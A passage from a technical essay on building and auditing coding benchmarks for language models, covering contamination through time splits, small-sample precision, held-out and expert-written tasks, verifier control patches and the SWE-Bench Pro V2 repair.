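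The difficulty ratings come from a language model that the team trained on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified. The same model also judges whether an issue is clear and whether its tests are fair, but much less well. On 413 validation examples, it judged clarity correctly 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% it would have scored by giving every issue the more common label. If high scores mark problems, as they did in the original reviews, it caught only 20% of the unclear issues and 42% of the unfair tests.

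The monthly rounds therefore include further checks, which Badertdinov described in the 2026 talk. After filtering tasks several times with language models, the team draws 10% more than it needs and has agents attempt them, because a faulty test may be noticed only when a reasonable solution fails it. People then check by hand that each remaining task is solvable and hard enough to be useful.

About 30 models attempt the finished tasks in the same simple scaffold, five times per task. The leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), reports the average resolved rate and pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once and 34 every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less dependable, solving 42 at least once but only 24 every time.

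Some flaws probably get past these checks. In October 2025, the models together solved 72.5% of the tasks at least once. The rest could be hard or broken, and OpenAI's audits found many broken tasks among those that models often fail. In February 2026, for some larger tasks, the team began giving models the names and signatures of the functions that the tests call, so that valid solutions would not fail over a mismatched name.

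### SWE-bench-Live's rules and schedule

To build SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues started with 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars. They kept the 3,316 that also had more than 200 forks, more than 200 issues and pull requests, and at least 60% Python code. Of these, 2,609 had a suitable licence. From these, the team took only issues created since January 2024 and ran the tests several times to remove tasks with unstable results. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories.

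The benchmark then grew quickly. The project's website, SWE-bench-Live (2025), reported 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories in June 2025, and a later version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gives 1,890 from 223. In September 2025, the team decided to add 50 checked tasks a month to the main test set, according to the project's code page, Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*. The team froze two smaller sets, Lite and Verified, to keep leaderboard comparisons fair and costs manageable.

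The schedule was hard to keep. In March 2026, the SWE-bench-Live page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still listed the Python set as last updated on September 18, 2025. The team had meanwhile released tasks in other languages and for Windows. Readers who want fresh tasks can check the date of the newest one instead of relying on the word "live" in a benchmark's name.

Microsoft also warns that tasks can stop working over time. It advises evaluators to first run the reference patches three times and drop any task that fails, and it lets them report scores on the remaining tasks. This keeps broken tasks from counting against a model, but two evaluators may then report scores on slightly different sets of tasks.

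### Whether a newer task can be contaminated

Badertdinov argues that time splits are "the only way" to build an open benchmark free of contamination. The underlying argument is that a task newer than a model's cutoff cannot have been in its training data. It depends on four premises:

1. The task's date is when its material first became public.
2. The model's stated cutoff is true.
3. No later training used newer data.
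4. Nothing very similar to the task existed before the cutoff.

An issue, its fix and its tests can appear months apart, so it matters which date a benchmark uses. If it uses the merge date, a "new" task could come from an issue that had been public for a year, perhaps with a suggested fix like Grosse's. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live both select tasks by the date of the issue, which is safer because the fix normally comes later. This rule can still fail if a developer fixed the bug in a development branch before anyone reported it. Contest problems may also circulate privately before the contest, according to systems-analysis.ru.

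Stated training cutoffs are harder to trust. Some developers give no precise date, and a published date may cover only the first stage of training. Later stages can use newer data, and for coding models, much of that later training uses tasks like these. Badertdinov says that leading AI companies have trained on SWE-rebench's public dataset. The team also publishes past leaderboard tasks, so later models can be trained on them.

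SWE-rebench deals with both problems by using the model's release date instead of its cutoff. A released model cannot have trained on a later issue, provided its developer doesn't update it under the same name. The leaderboard marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. The drawback is that a model has no clean tasks on the day it comes out. The version of GPT-5.4 on the leaderboard dates from March 5, 2026, so its result on the February tasks is potentially contaminated by this rule. However, its developer is unlikely to have trained on issues only a few weeks old.

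No cutoff date can exclude new tasks that closely resemble older ones. Suppose another web framework has the same flaw as Django's username check, and a user reports it next month. The task would be new, but its solution, replacing `$` with `\Z`, has been public for years. A model that learned the fix from Django could reuse it, as a human programmer could. Whether this counts as contamination or ordinary knowledge depends on how similar the two tasks are.

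A time split based on issue dates and release dates serves its main purpose, because a model has almost certainly not trained on the developers' own fix. "Contamination-free", the term in Jain and colleagues' title, is still too strong. A time split also does not remove a model's general familiarity with a project, which helped agents in the experiments with disguised repositories.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

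Time splits can also help *detect* contamination. If a model scores higher on tasks from before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the older solutions. But the newer tasks may simply be harder. To allow for that, an evaluator can run a second model, a control, whose cutoff is earlier than both windows. The control cannot have seen any of the tasks, so any change in its score reflects the tasks themselves or chance. Write $A$ for the scores of the model under suspicion and $C$ for those of the control:

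$$\text{excess drop} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}}) .$$

With invented numbers:

| | Older window | Newer window | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| Control | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Excess drop | | | 6 points |

Judging by the control, harder tasks account for 10 points of the suspected model's 16-point drop. Without the control, one would attribute the whole drop to contamination.

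The remaining 6 points are also uncertain, because subtracting the control's drop is valid only if harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. If they instead lower both scores by the same proportion, the suspected model should lose a fifth of its score, as the control did. That is 12 points, which leaves an excess of 4. A control with an older cutoff is also usually a weaker model, so a change in difficulty may affect the two models differently.

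Chance matters even more. If each window has 100 tasks and the two models get different results on 30 tasks in each, the 95% interval for the excess drop is about ±15 points. Narrowing it to ±6 points would take more than 600 tasks per window.

### What real comparisons found

LiveCodeBench reports the clearest case of apparent contamination. A 33-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of LeetCode problems released in May 2023 but about 0% of those released in September, the month DeepSeek released its coding models. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop that large, even though each two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems. Harder problems do not explain it either, since Jain and colleagues found no significant month-to-month change in the scores of GPT-4 Turbo or Mistral Large. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed unusually high scores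 on the July and August contests and acknowledged possible contamination.

Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all models. LeetCode's problems may have been more common in the training data, though the paper doesn't establish this. A smaller drop is harder to interpret. Mistral's coding model Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, but without a control, nobody can tell how much of that drop is due to harder problems.

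The SWE-rebench paper compares models' scores on repository tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1's score clearly fell. The other four models in the table came out in 2024, before either period, so they can serve as controls.

| Model | January | March–April | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
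| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

GPT-4.1 dropped about 6 points relative to the controls, which gained 1.9 points on average. Chance is a simpler explanation for this than contamination. Judging from the published percentages, the first window had only about 117 tasks and the second about 105, so GPT-4.1's own change has a margin of up to 12 points either way. OpenAI also gives the model's cutoff as June 2024, before both windows. Contamination would therefore require later training on data from early 2025, which is possible for a model released in April 2025.

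The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December 2024 version on SWE-bench Verified (39.7% against 35.2%) but 0.6 points lower on SWE-rebench's 105 March–April tasks. Badertdinov and the SWE-rebench team say that this may indicate contamination of the older benchmark. The scores fit that explanation, but 105 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement of four or five points.

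Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap between benchmarks. Under the same settings, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. The researchers suggest that models may have overfitted to SWE-bench, but difficulty probably explains much of the gap. Engineers had removed vague and unfair tasks from Verified, but SWE-bench-Live's tasks were not screened this way. Its fixes are also larger, with a median of 24 changed lines in two files. The system's success rate fell from 48% on the smallest fixes to under 10% on those that touch three or more files.

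Results within SWE-bench-Live are more informative because the selection rules stay the same. The same system resolved 22.96% of tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of the others, although the SWE-bench repositories are larger. Familiarity with those projects could explain the difference, but the first group has only 216 tasks, too few to rule out chance. The resolved rate stayed roughly level for issues from five quarters, early 2024 to early 2025. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that newer issues aren't harder. The level rate is weak evidence about contamination, because nearly all the tasks are older than the model, which was released in February 2025.

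### The precision of a small window

A month of tasks is a small sample of all the tasks a benchmark could have used. If a model's true pass rate is $p$ and a window has $M$ tasks, an approximate 95% interval extends either side of the score by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} .$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is 50%.

| Window | Tasks | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A typical month | 50 | 14 points |
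| SWE-rebench, March–May 2026 | 110 | 9 points |
| SWE-rebench, 2025 paper | 294 | 6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4 points |
| All SWE-rebench leaderboard tasks, June 2026 | 860 | 3 points |

The figure of 860 comes from *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026), the published collection of all the leaderboard's tasks. Pooling these tasks gives a precise score, but only for models released before most of them appeared. The newest models, which people most want to compare, have the fewest clean tasks.

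The standard errors on the leaderboard measure only how much a model's score varies when it attempts the same tasks again, not how much it depends on which tasks were collected that month. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on 57 tasks in February 2026 with a standard error of 0.66 points, which gives a 95% interval of little more than a point either way for those same tasks. Because Opus solved most of them either every time or never, making five attempts at each adds little information about how it would do on other tasks. Its interval for tasks of this kind in general is about 12 points either way.

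Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, since an easy month helps both. If one model passes six tasks that the other fails, and fails four that the other passes, it leads by 3.5 points on 57 tasks, with a margin of error of about 11 points. In February, first and eleventh place were 5.4 points apart, or about three tasks. The order of those eleven models is therefore mostly uninformative, although the gap to the bottom of the table, at 33.3%, is real.

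SWE-rebench has since moved towards larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. Collecting tasks for longer makes the results more precise, but the oldest tasks are up to three months old when the results appear, and more new models have been released after them.

### Comparing scores from different months

Several models took part in both the January and February 2026 rounds. AI-Radar (2026) gives the January scores, which cover 48 tasks.

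| System | January | February | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

The same models were tested in both months, so better models are unlikely to explain the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% in January and 65.3% on the February tasks. A new model that scored 60% in February would look far better than Opus if compared with its January score, even though Opus did better on the February tasks.

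The tasks may have been easier in February. With windows this small, a difference of up to 19 points can also arise by chance. That month the team also removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped a limit of 80 steps per task and supplied the function names mentioned above. Claude Code has its own scaffold, so the first two changes probably did not affect it, and its score rose much less. This suggests that these changes account for part of the increase, although the team also switched off Claude Code's web search in February.

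Keeping the mix of tasks constant would help only a little. In the SWE-rebench data, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 28.6% of tasks whose fix changes one file and about 20% of the rest. If the share of one-file tasks rose from 50% to 70%, the model's score would go up by less than two points. File count is a crude measure of difficulty, and a better measure might show a larger effect.

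A more direct solution is to run older models on each new set of tasks. The change in their scores shows how much easier or harder the new set is, and evaluators can adjust for it when they compare newer models. This need not cost much. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $1.12 per problem. If that is the price of one attempt, five attempts at all 57 tasks cost about $320. Several older models are better than one, because a very weak model's score barely changes with difficulty, and scores change by different amounts for different models, as GLM-5's gain of 20.7 points shows.

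SWE-rebench tests current models on new tasks but regularly retires older models. In March 2026 it dropped ten, including GPT-5.1-Codex, and they have no score in the February window. To compare a 2026 model with one from early 2025, a reader has to compare them indirectly, through a series of models whose test periods overlap, and each step adds error. Developers also withdraw some older models, which makes them impossible to run.

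Anchor tasks, a fixed group that every model attempts along with the new tasks, avoid the need to keep old models running. If February's models do no better than January's on the anchors but score 14 points higher on the monthly tasks, the monthly tasks or the method have probably become easier. If February's models also score higher on the anchors, some of the rise may be a real improvement.

Anchor tasks are hard to keep uncontaminated. SWE-bench-Live's frozen Lite set of 300 tasks from October 2024 to March 2025 could serve as anchors, but those tasks are public, and Microsoft warns that Claude 4.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of July 2025, may have been trained on the answers. A newer model could score higher because its training data included the fixes, and an evaluator who trusted the anchors would mistake contamination for progress. Private anchors would avoid this, but outsiders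 could not inspect them for faulty tests. Re-running older models on new tasks is more reliable while those models remain available, since they cannot have trained on tasks that appeared after their release.

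## Writing original tasks and holding them back

A time split protects a task only until the next generation of models trains on it. Benchmark builders who want longer protection limit what is public. They can write a task whose solution has never existed anywhere, keep the task unpublished, or use code that isn't public. People often call a benchmark with any of these features "private" or "contamination-free", but each feature prevents a different kind of exposure.

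| Protection | What a model cannot have seen | What it may still have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Original solution | The fix, until someone publishes it | The repository |
| Held-out task | The benchmark's instruction and verifier | The fix, if it comes from a public pull request |
| Private code | The repository, its history and its fixes | Similar code elsewhere |

If the SWE-bench team had kept the Django username task secret, no model could have linked the identifier django__django-11099 to a benchmark entry, but the corrected pattern would still be in Django's public source code. A feature request written for Django today has no public solution, although models know Django well. Moving the same request to a company's private program would remove that familiarity too.

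If a held-out task comes from a public project, an agent with internet access can look up the fix during a run. Writing an original task with an original solution prevents this because there is no fix to look up.

### SWE-Bench Pro's licences and private sets

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks published? | Code public? |
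|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | No | No |

The benchmark's tasks were found by comparing consecutive commits in each project's history, so the project's developers had already written a solution to every task. The benchmark excludes changes of ten lines or fewer and includes at most 100 tasks from each repository. Its commercial set uses repositories bought from startups.

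The public and held-out sets use only projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use and change the code, but require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI expected these terms to keep the code out of companies' training data. Scale AI calls the choice a "legal deterrent".

The deterrent did not prevent contamination of the public set. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro. But models may have learned the answers from copies of the benchmark rather than from the original repositories, so these signs don't prove that developers ignored the licences. OpenAI found milder recall on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. The licences may explain the difference, but so may the benchmark's later release and longer patches. A fair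 test would compare how well models recall fixes of similar size and age from copyleft projects and from other projects.

Licences also don't stop an agent from looking up a fix during a run, and such lookups inflated some scores in Jain's experiments. OpenAI notes that the best models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but it isn't known how much of that rise came from better programming.

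The commercial set is much better protected, and models scored lower on it.

| Model | Public set, $2 limit per task | Public set, main results | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | not reported | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company code, but the models' unfamiliarity with that code could also explain it. GPT-5's gap could be either 10 points or 26, because it is unclear which public score was produced under the same limits as the commercial one.

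The team kept the held-out set to check later for overfitting. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, it has probably trained on the published set. With this many tasks, a gap of more than about five points is unlikely to be chance, but it could reflect a difference in difficulty, since the two sets use different repositories. The held-out fixes are public too, so the check would miss a model that had memorised the pull requests behind both sets.

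### DeepSWE's original tasks

Datacurve, by contrast, published the original tasks in DeepSWE. Engineers wrote the 113 tasks for 91 active open-source projects, and Epoch AI notes that the projects never merged the solutions. In a 2026 talk, Datacurve engineer James Shi said that the company runs a platform where programmers set challenges and compete for bounties, and that many of the task writers are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write for. They know what a project might want next and whether its maintainers would accept a given change.

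The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The reference solutions are much longer, averaging 668 lines according to Datacurve.

Since no developers' tests exist for an original task, the writer also has to create the verifier. DeepSWE's verifiers check a program's behaviour from outside, so the programmer can organise the code inside in any way. In a small example that accompanies Shi's talk, a function called `runHook` runs code that the caller supplies and must wait for it to finish. One test supplies code that finishes immediately. Another supplies code that pauses for ten milliseconds, and checks that `runHook` doesn't finish first. The second test matters because models often implement only part of a request. Shi's team saw such omissions in about two thirds of the Claude runs it examined.

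DeepSWE came out on May 26, 2026. Within five days, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, had run every reference solution through its own verifier. All 113 failed on the first attempt because the audit's own setup was missing a Docker plugin. After Kim fixed this, four reference solutions still failed, including one for the monitoring program Prometheus, and each failed again when run alone. Kim did not determine whether the cause was broken tasks, flaky tests or outdated environments.

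Four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark. Datacurve's own audit of a 30-task sample had put DeepSWE's false rejections at only 1.1%. If the four faults were already present then, a random sample of 30 tasks would have missed all of them about 29% of the time.

The closest thing to a reply came in June, when Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced that the company had fixed outdated dependencies and removed flaky tests on some tasks. Those problems were two of the three causes Kim had suggested, so the repairs may cover the four tasks. Anyone can check by repeating Kim's audit, which cost less than a dollar.

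Kim also questioned how well Datacurve had shown that its tasks were original. Kim checked one task and found nothing like its solution in the project's code, pull requests or issues. Datacurve later searched the repositories behind its tasks and reported that, as of June 5, none contained a similar change. That could change at any time, because a project's developers may think of the same feature and add it.

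Publishing the tasks is more certain to end the protection. The public download includes each task's hidden tests and reference solution, so any model trained since May 2026 may have seen them.

### Control patches in ExpertCrowd-SWE

After its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in November with 100 original tasks. The researchers released 24 of them and held back the other 76. The task writers are engineers from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists. They are not allowed to use a bug that anyone has fixed in public or any code from an employer. The median instruction is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

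Unlike SWE-bench, ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. A task's verifier has several criteria with scores $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Some criteria are "blockers", which cap the score at a value $\kappa$ if the patch fails them. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against editing the project's tests, and failing a gate means a score of zero. The score for one run is

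$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if only a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a patch earns 0.85 on its criteria but fails a blocker, a cap of 0.60 lowers its score to 0.60. Because patches can earn partial credit, these scores are not resolved rates. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full marks.

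Vrdoljak and colleagues test each verifier before they use it. Besides the two usual control runs, on the reference solution and the untouched code, they grade a patch that only adds a comment, which must score 0. Nearly half the tasks also come with control patches, whose correct grades the builder already knows. Alternative patches solve the task differently and must pass (35 tasks). Lazy patches do little or nothing and must score low (42 tasks). Adversarial patches are written to cheat, for instance by handling only the inputs in the tests, and must fail (30 tasks).

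The Django username task shows what these add. The table lists three possible faults in a verifier for this task that the two usual control runs don't detect.

| Fault in the verifier | Control patch that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Compares the pattern's text with the developers' version | Alternative: Grosse's pattern with `\A` and `\Z` fails, though it is correct |
| Tests only the ASCII validator | Lazy: a fix to that validator alone passes |
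| Tries only one username that ends in a newline | Adversarial: code that rejects just that username passes |

The reference patch and the unchanged code provide only one example each of a correct and a wrong solution. Control patches add more examples of both, chosen where mistakes are likely.

The control patches are still only a few examples. If a verifier rejects one in five correct solutions, a single alternative chosen at random has a one-in-five chance of exposing the fault, and 65 of the 100 tasks have no alternative patch. An engineer who writes both the verifier and the control patches might also overlook the same thing in both. Senior engineers reviewed every task, but Vrdoljak and colleagues list an independent audit of grades as future work, so the verifiers' error rates are unknown.

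Such an audit is more important because the final tasks were chosen for being hard for current models, and a verifier that rejects correct work makes a task look hard. On the hardest task, an extension to a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be very difficult, or its verifier may check for something that the instruction doesn't make clear. Someone would have to read the task and the models' patches to find out which.

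### Whether secret tasks can be trusted

The argument for keeping tasks secret is that public tasks eventually enter training data, whatever their builders do to prevent it. This may already have happened to DeepSWE. On its leaderboard in October 2026, four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE the same four models' scores spanned 34.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Training on DeepSWE's published tasks could produce this pattern, but there is no direct evidence that such training occurred, and Vrdoljak and colleagues caution that the benchmarks also differ in their scoring, harnesses and tasks.

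The argument against holding tasks back is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public set, and Kim could audit DeepSWE, only because the files were available. Scale AI's 858 held-out tasks are meant to mirror the public ones, about 30% of which OpenAI judged to be broken. A similar share of the held-out tasks may be broken.

Testing a model through its provider's servers also reveals part of each task to the provider. The agent sends the provider the instruction, every file it opens and every command's output. The hidden tests and the reference solution stay with the evaluator, but the provider receives the model's attempts, some of which are correct. The task writers for ExpertCrowd-SWE tried each task five times on Claude Opus 5 while building it, so Anthropic's servers had received even the held-out tasks before the benchmark existed. A contract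 can forbid a provider to train on such data, but the evaluator has to trust the provider to comply. If a model's weights are downloadable, evaluators can avoid the problem by running it on their own machines.

An AI laboratory that tests its own model on its own tasks doesn't have to send the tasks to anybody, but readers have to trust the laboratory completely. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI's announcement included no scores for competitors' models and no description of the tasks. Without the number of tasks, a reader cannot tell whether the gain of 4.6 points could be due to chance. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores on internal benchmarks. Such benchmarks are weak public evidence, but they can be very useful to the companies that own them, which can inspect every failure.

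Specific Labs built Real-SWE from private programs that it licensed from other businesses. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports tests of eight combinations of model and scaffold on ten tasks, eight times each. It shows the full instruction for only one task, in which a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out how each business on the platform handles tax, and get rates from an outside authority for some of them. A model cannot have memorised the private code, and the work is closer to an ordinary programmer's job than most open-source bug fixes are.

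Ten tasks are too few for a ranking. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra second with 33.8%, a difference of four runs out of 80. If a model tends to pass a given task either every time or never, the margin of error on a score of 38.8% is about 30 points either way. Specific Labs requires that everything the verifier checks be stated in the instruction or reasonably discoverable. Auditors of the public benchmarks disagreed about what counts as discoverable, and no outsider can inspect these tasks.

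Most of these builders have something to gain from the results. Datacurve sells training data for coding models, and Shi describes DeepSWE as part of the company's effort to show that its data improves models. Scale AI sells training data too. Both companies benefit when models do badly on a benchmark, because low scores show a need for such data. Toptal benefits if people believe that good benchmarks require expert engineers, and a laboratory benefits when its newest model beats its last one. These interests make the results harder to accept without a way to check them, especially from the builders who publish least, but they don't make the results wrong.

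Releasing part of a benchmark is a reasonable compromise. If the 24 public tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE are a random sample and an auditor finds no broken ones among them, it is unlikely that more than about ten of the 100 are broken. If Toptal released its best tasks instead, the audit is weak evidence about the rest. A benchmark's owner could also let independent auditors inspect the held-out tasks under a confidentiality agreement, which would answer much of the objection at little risk.

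The released tasks can also reveal contamination. If later models improve much more on the 24 public tasks than on the 76 hidden ones, they have probably trained on the public ones. This works only for large effects because, judging from the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's scores, a gap of up to about 11 points between the two groups could arise by chance.

### Cost and scale

Expert-written benchmarks are small. Thirty-nine engineers worked on tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, and the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. SWE-rebench's automatic pipeline produced 21,336 tasks, about 200 times as many.

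Checking tasks takes a lot of time, on top of the time spent writing them. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0. At that rate, reviewing 100 tasks would take 300 hours, and reviewing all the tasks in SWE-rebench would take about 64,000 hours, or 32 years of full-time work for one person.

Long tasks also cost more to run. According to Datacurve, Claude Fable 5 at its highest setting cost an average of $21.63 per DeepSWE task in June 2026, so four attempts at all 113 tasks would cost about $9,800. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.12 per problem on SWE-rebench, though task length explains only part of the difference because the models also differ.

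Partial credit recovers some of the precision that a small benchmark loses. With 100 tasks and pass-or-fail grades, the margin of error on a score near 50% can reach 10 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues report margins of 3.3 to 5.5 points with partial credit. The margins are smaller because a patch that completes most of a task gets a higher grade than one that does nothing. That precision depends on sensible weights, which the task writer sets by judgement.

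A hundred carefully checked tasks are more useful for comparing the strongest models than thousands with unknown faults. Training needs far more tasks than experts can write, and it can tolerate more errors. A small benchmark is also expensive to replace. If the 76 held-out tasks leaked, Toptal would have to commission new ones, whereas SWE-rebench can collect another month of pull requests.

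## Repairing, versioning and retiring a benchmark

The owner of a faulty or outdated benchmark has four options.

| Decision | What the owner does | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Corrects or removes faulty tasks | Wrong grades | Models may still remember the solutions |
| Refresh | Adds new tasks made in the same way | Old tasks in the training data | The method's faults recur in the new tasks |
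| Replacement | Moves to a benchmark with a different design | Tasks that are too easy, or a design that nobody can fix | The new benchmark's faults are still unknown |
| Retirement | Stops reporting the score | A number that misleads readers | Nothing measures the ability until a successor exists |

Repairing a benchmark usually brings it closer to saturation, because strong models stop losing points to faulty tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

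### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro V2

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it on February 23, 2026, saying that the tests rejected correct solutions and that models had trained on the answers. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks existed. But its evidence for Pro was milder signs of contamination, which did not show whether Pro's tests accepted correct solutions. In July, OpenAI audited Pro's tasks, judged about 30% of them broken, and withdrew the recommendation without naming a replacement.

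Scale AI then repaired the benchmark. It released the V2 tasks on September 22, according to a page on SWE-bench Pro (2026) by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. The paper by Dan and colleagues followed in October.

Others still use SWE-bench Verified despite OpenAI's decision. Epoch AI runs it but labels it "Flawed", and Morph lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. At that score, a model fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 in which OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws. Those passes may come from memory or guesswork, so the score is a poor way to compare the strongest models.

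### How the SWE-Bench Pro repair worked

Dan and colleagues started with the 731 public tasks and worked in stages:

1. They repaired 40 task images. In some of these tasks the reference patch contained test files, and in others the instruction lacked the standard template.
2. An automated audit checked every task, including whether its instruction matched its tests, and flagged 387. Engineers revised these and repeated the audit until about 700 tasks passed.
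3. In an "artifact audit", an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running any code. It looked for six patterns, such as a test that requires something the instruction omits. This flagged 161 tasks.
4. In a "failure audit", the team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds. A language model read the failed runs and decided whether the model or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, for a total of 200.
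5. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether each flag was right, and cited the line of the file that supported their decision.
6. When an engineer edited an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference patch. The edit stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests.
7. A final review covered the whole set and edited 340 more tasks. In 223 of these it changed only grading files.

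The team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. The other 251 changed only through fixes to the grading code that all tasks share.

About 700 tasks had passed the first automated audit, but the next two audits flagged 200 of them, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a task is sound. The flags were also unreliable, and the engineers rejected those on 45 tasks. Of the rejected flags, 26 were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. A team that acted on every flag automatically would have edited or dropped many sound tasks.

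Blind re-implementation, the sixth step, catches requirements that the tests check but the instruction still omits. An editor who has read the reference patch already knows these requirements and may not notice that they are missing. But the step tries only one more solution per task, so a test that rejects some other correct approach can go undetected. The 404 hours also allowed only about two hours per flagged task, and the reference solutions average 107 changed lines in four files, according to Scale AI.

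| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty verifier or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, about twice the share that OpenAI called broken. Most of the difference comes from 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed. Many of those changes narrowed a script to the relevant tests and may not have changed any grades. Excluding these 223 tasks leaves 257, or 35% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's figure.

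### Changing the instruction and leaving the tests alone

The engineers required the instruction to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They did not edit tests to match an instruction.

For example, in one task the agent has to make vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes, list the applications installed on a Mac. One hidden test supplies an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields are unreadable, and passes only if vuls reports the name as `Sample`. The original instruction was to preserve application names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace, so some agents fell back to the folder's name and reported `Sample.app`. The developers' patch removes the `.app`, but the instruction didn't include this requirement.

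The team kept the test as it was and added to the instruction that the name should fall back to the folder's name "with its .app extension removed". Changing the test to expect `Sample.app` would have made the developers' own patch fail, and accepting both names would have made the test less strict because of what models happened to write. No system had solved the task before the team edited the instruction, and all five that the team reports on solved it afterwards.

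The rule does not allow a builder to justify a bad test by describing it in the instruction. In a task from the webclients project, a function takes an `Element`, a part of a web page, according to the instruction, but the test passes it a whole `Document`. The engineers judged the test to be at fault and discarded the task. They also discarded tasks whose tests check incidental details of how the reference patch is written, because describing those details in the instruction would give the solution away.

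When tests are weak, this approach can lose tasks that could have been repaired. In one task from the program Flipt, the tests cover only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stores anything passes. A few more tests could have saved the task, but the engineers did not write them. V2 lost 33 tasks this way, and the engineers added a check to only one weak test.

Some weak tests probably remain. OpenAI's engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, twice as many as Dan and colleagues did. The failure audit could not find them because it covered only failed runs.

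### What the near-perfect scores show

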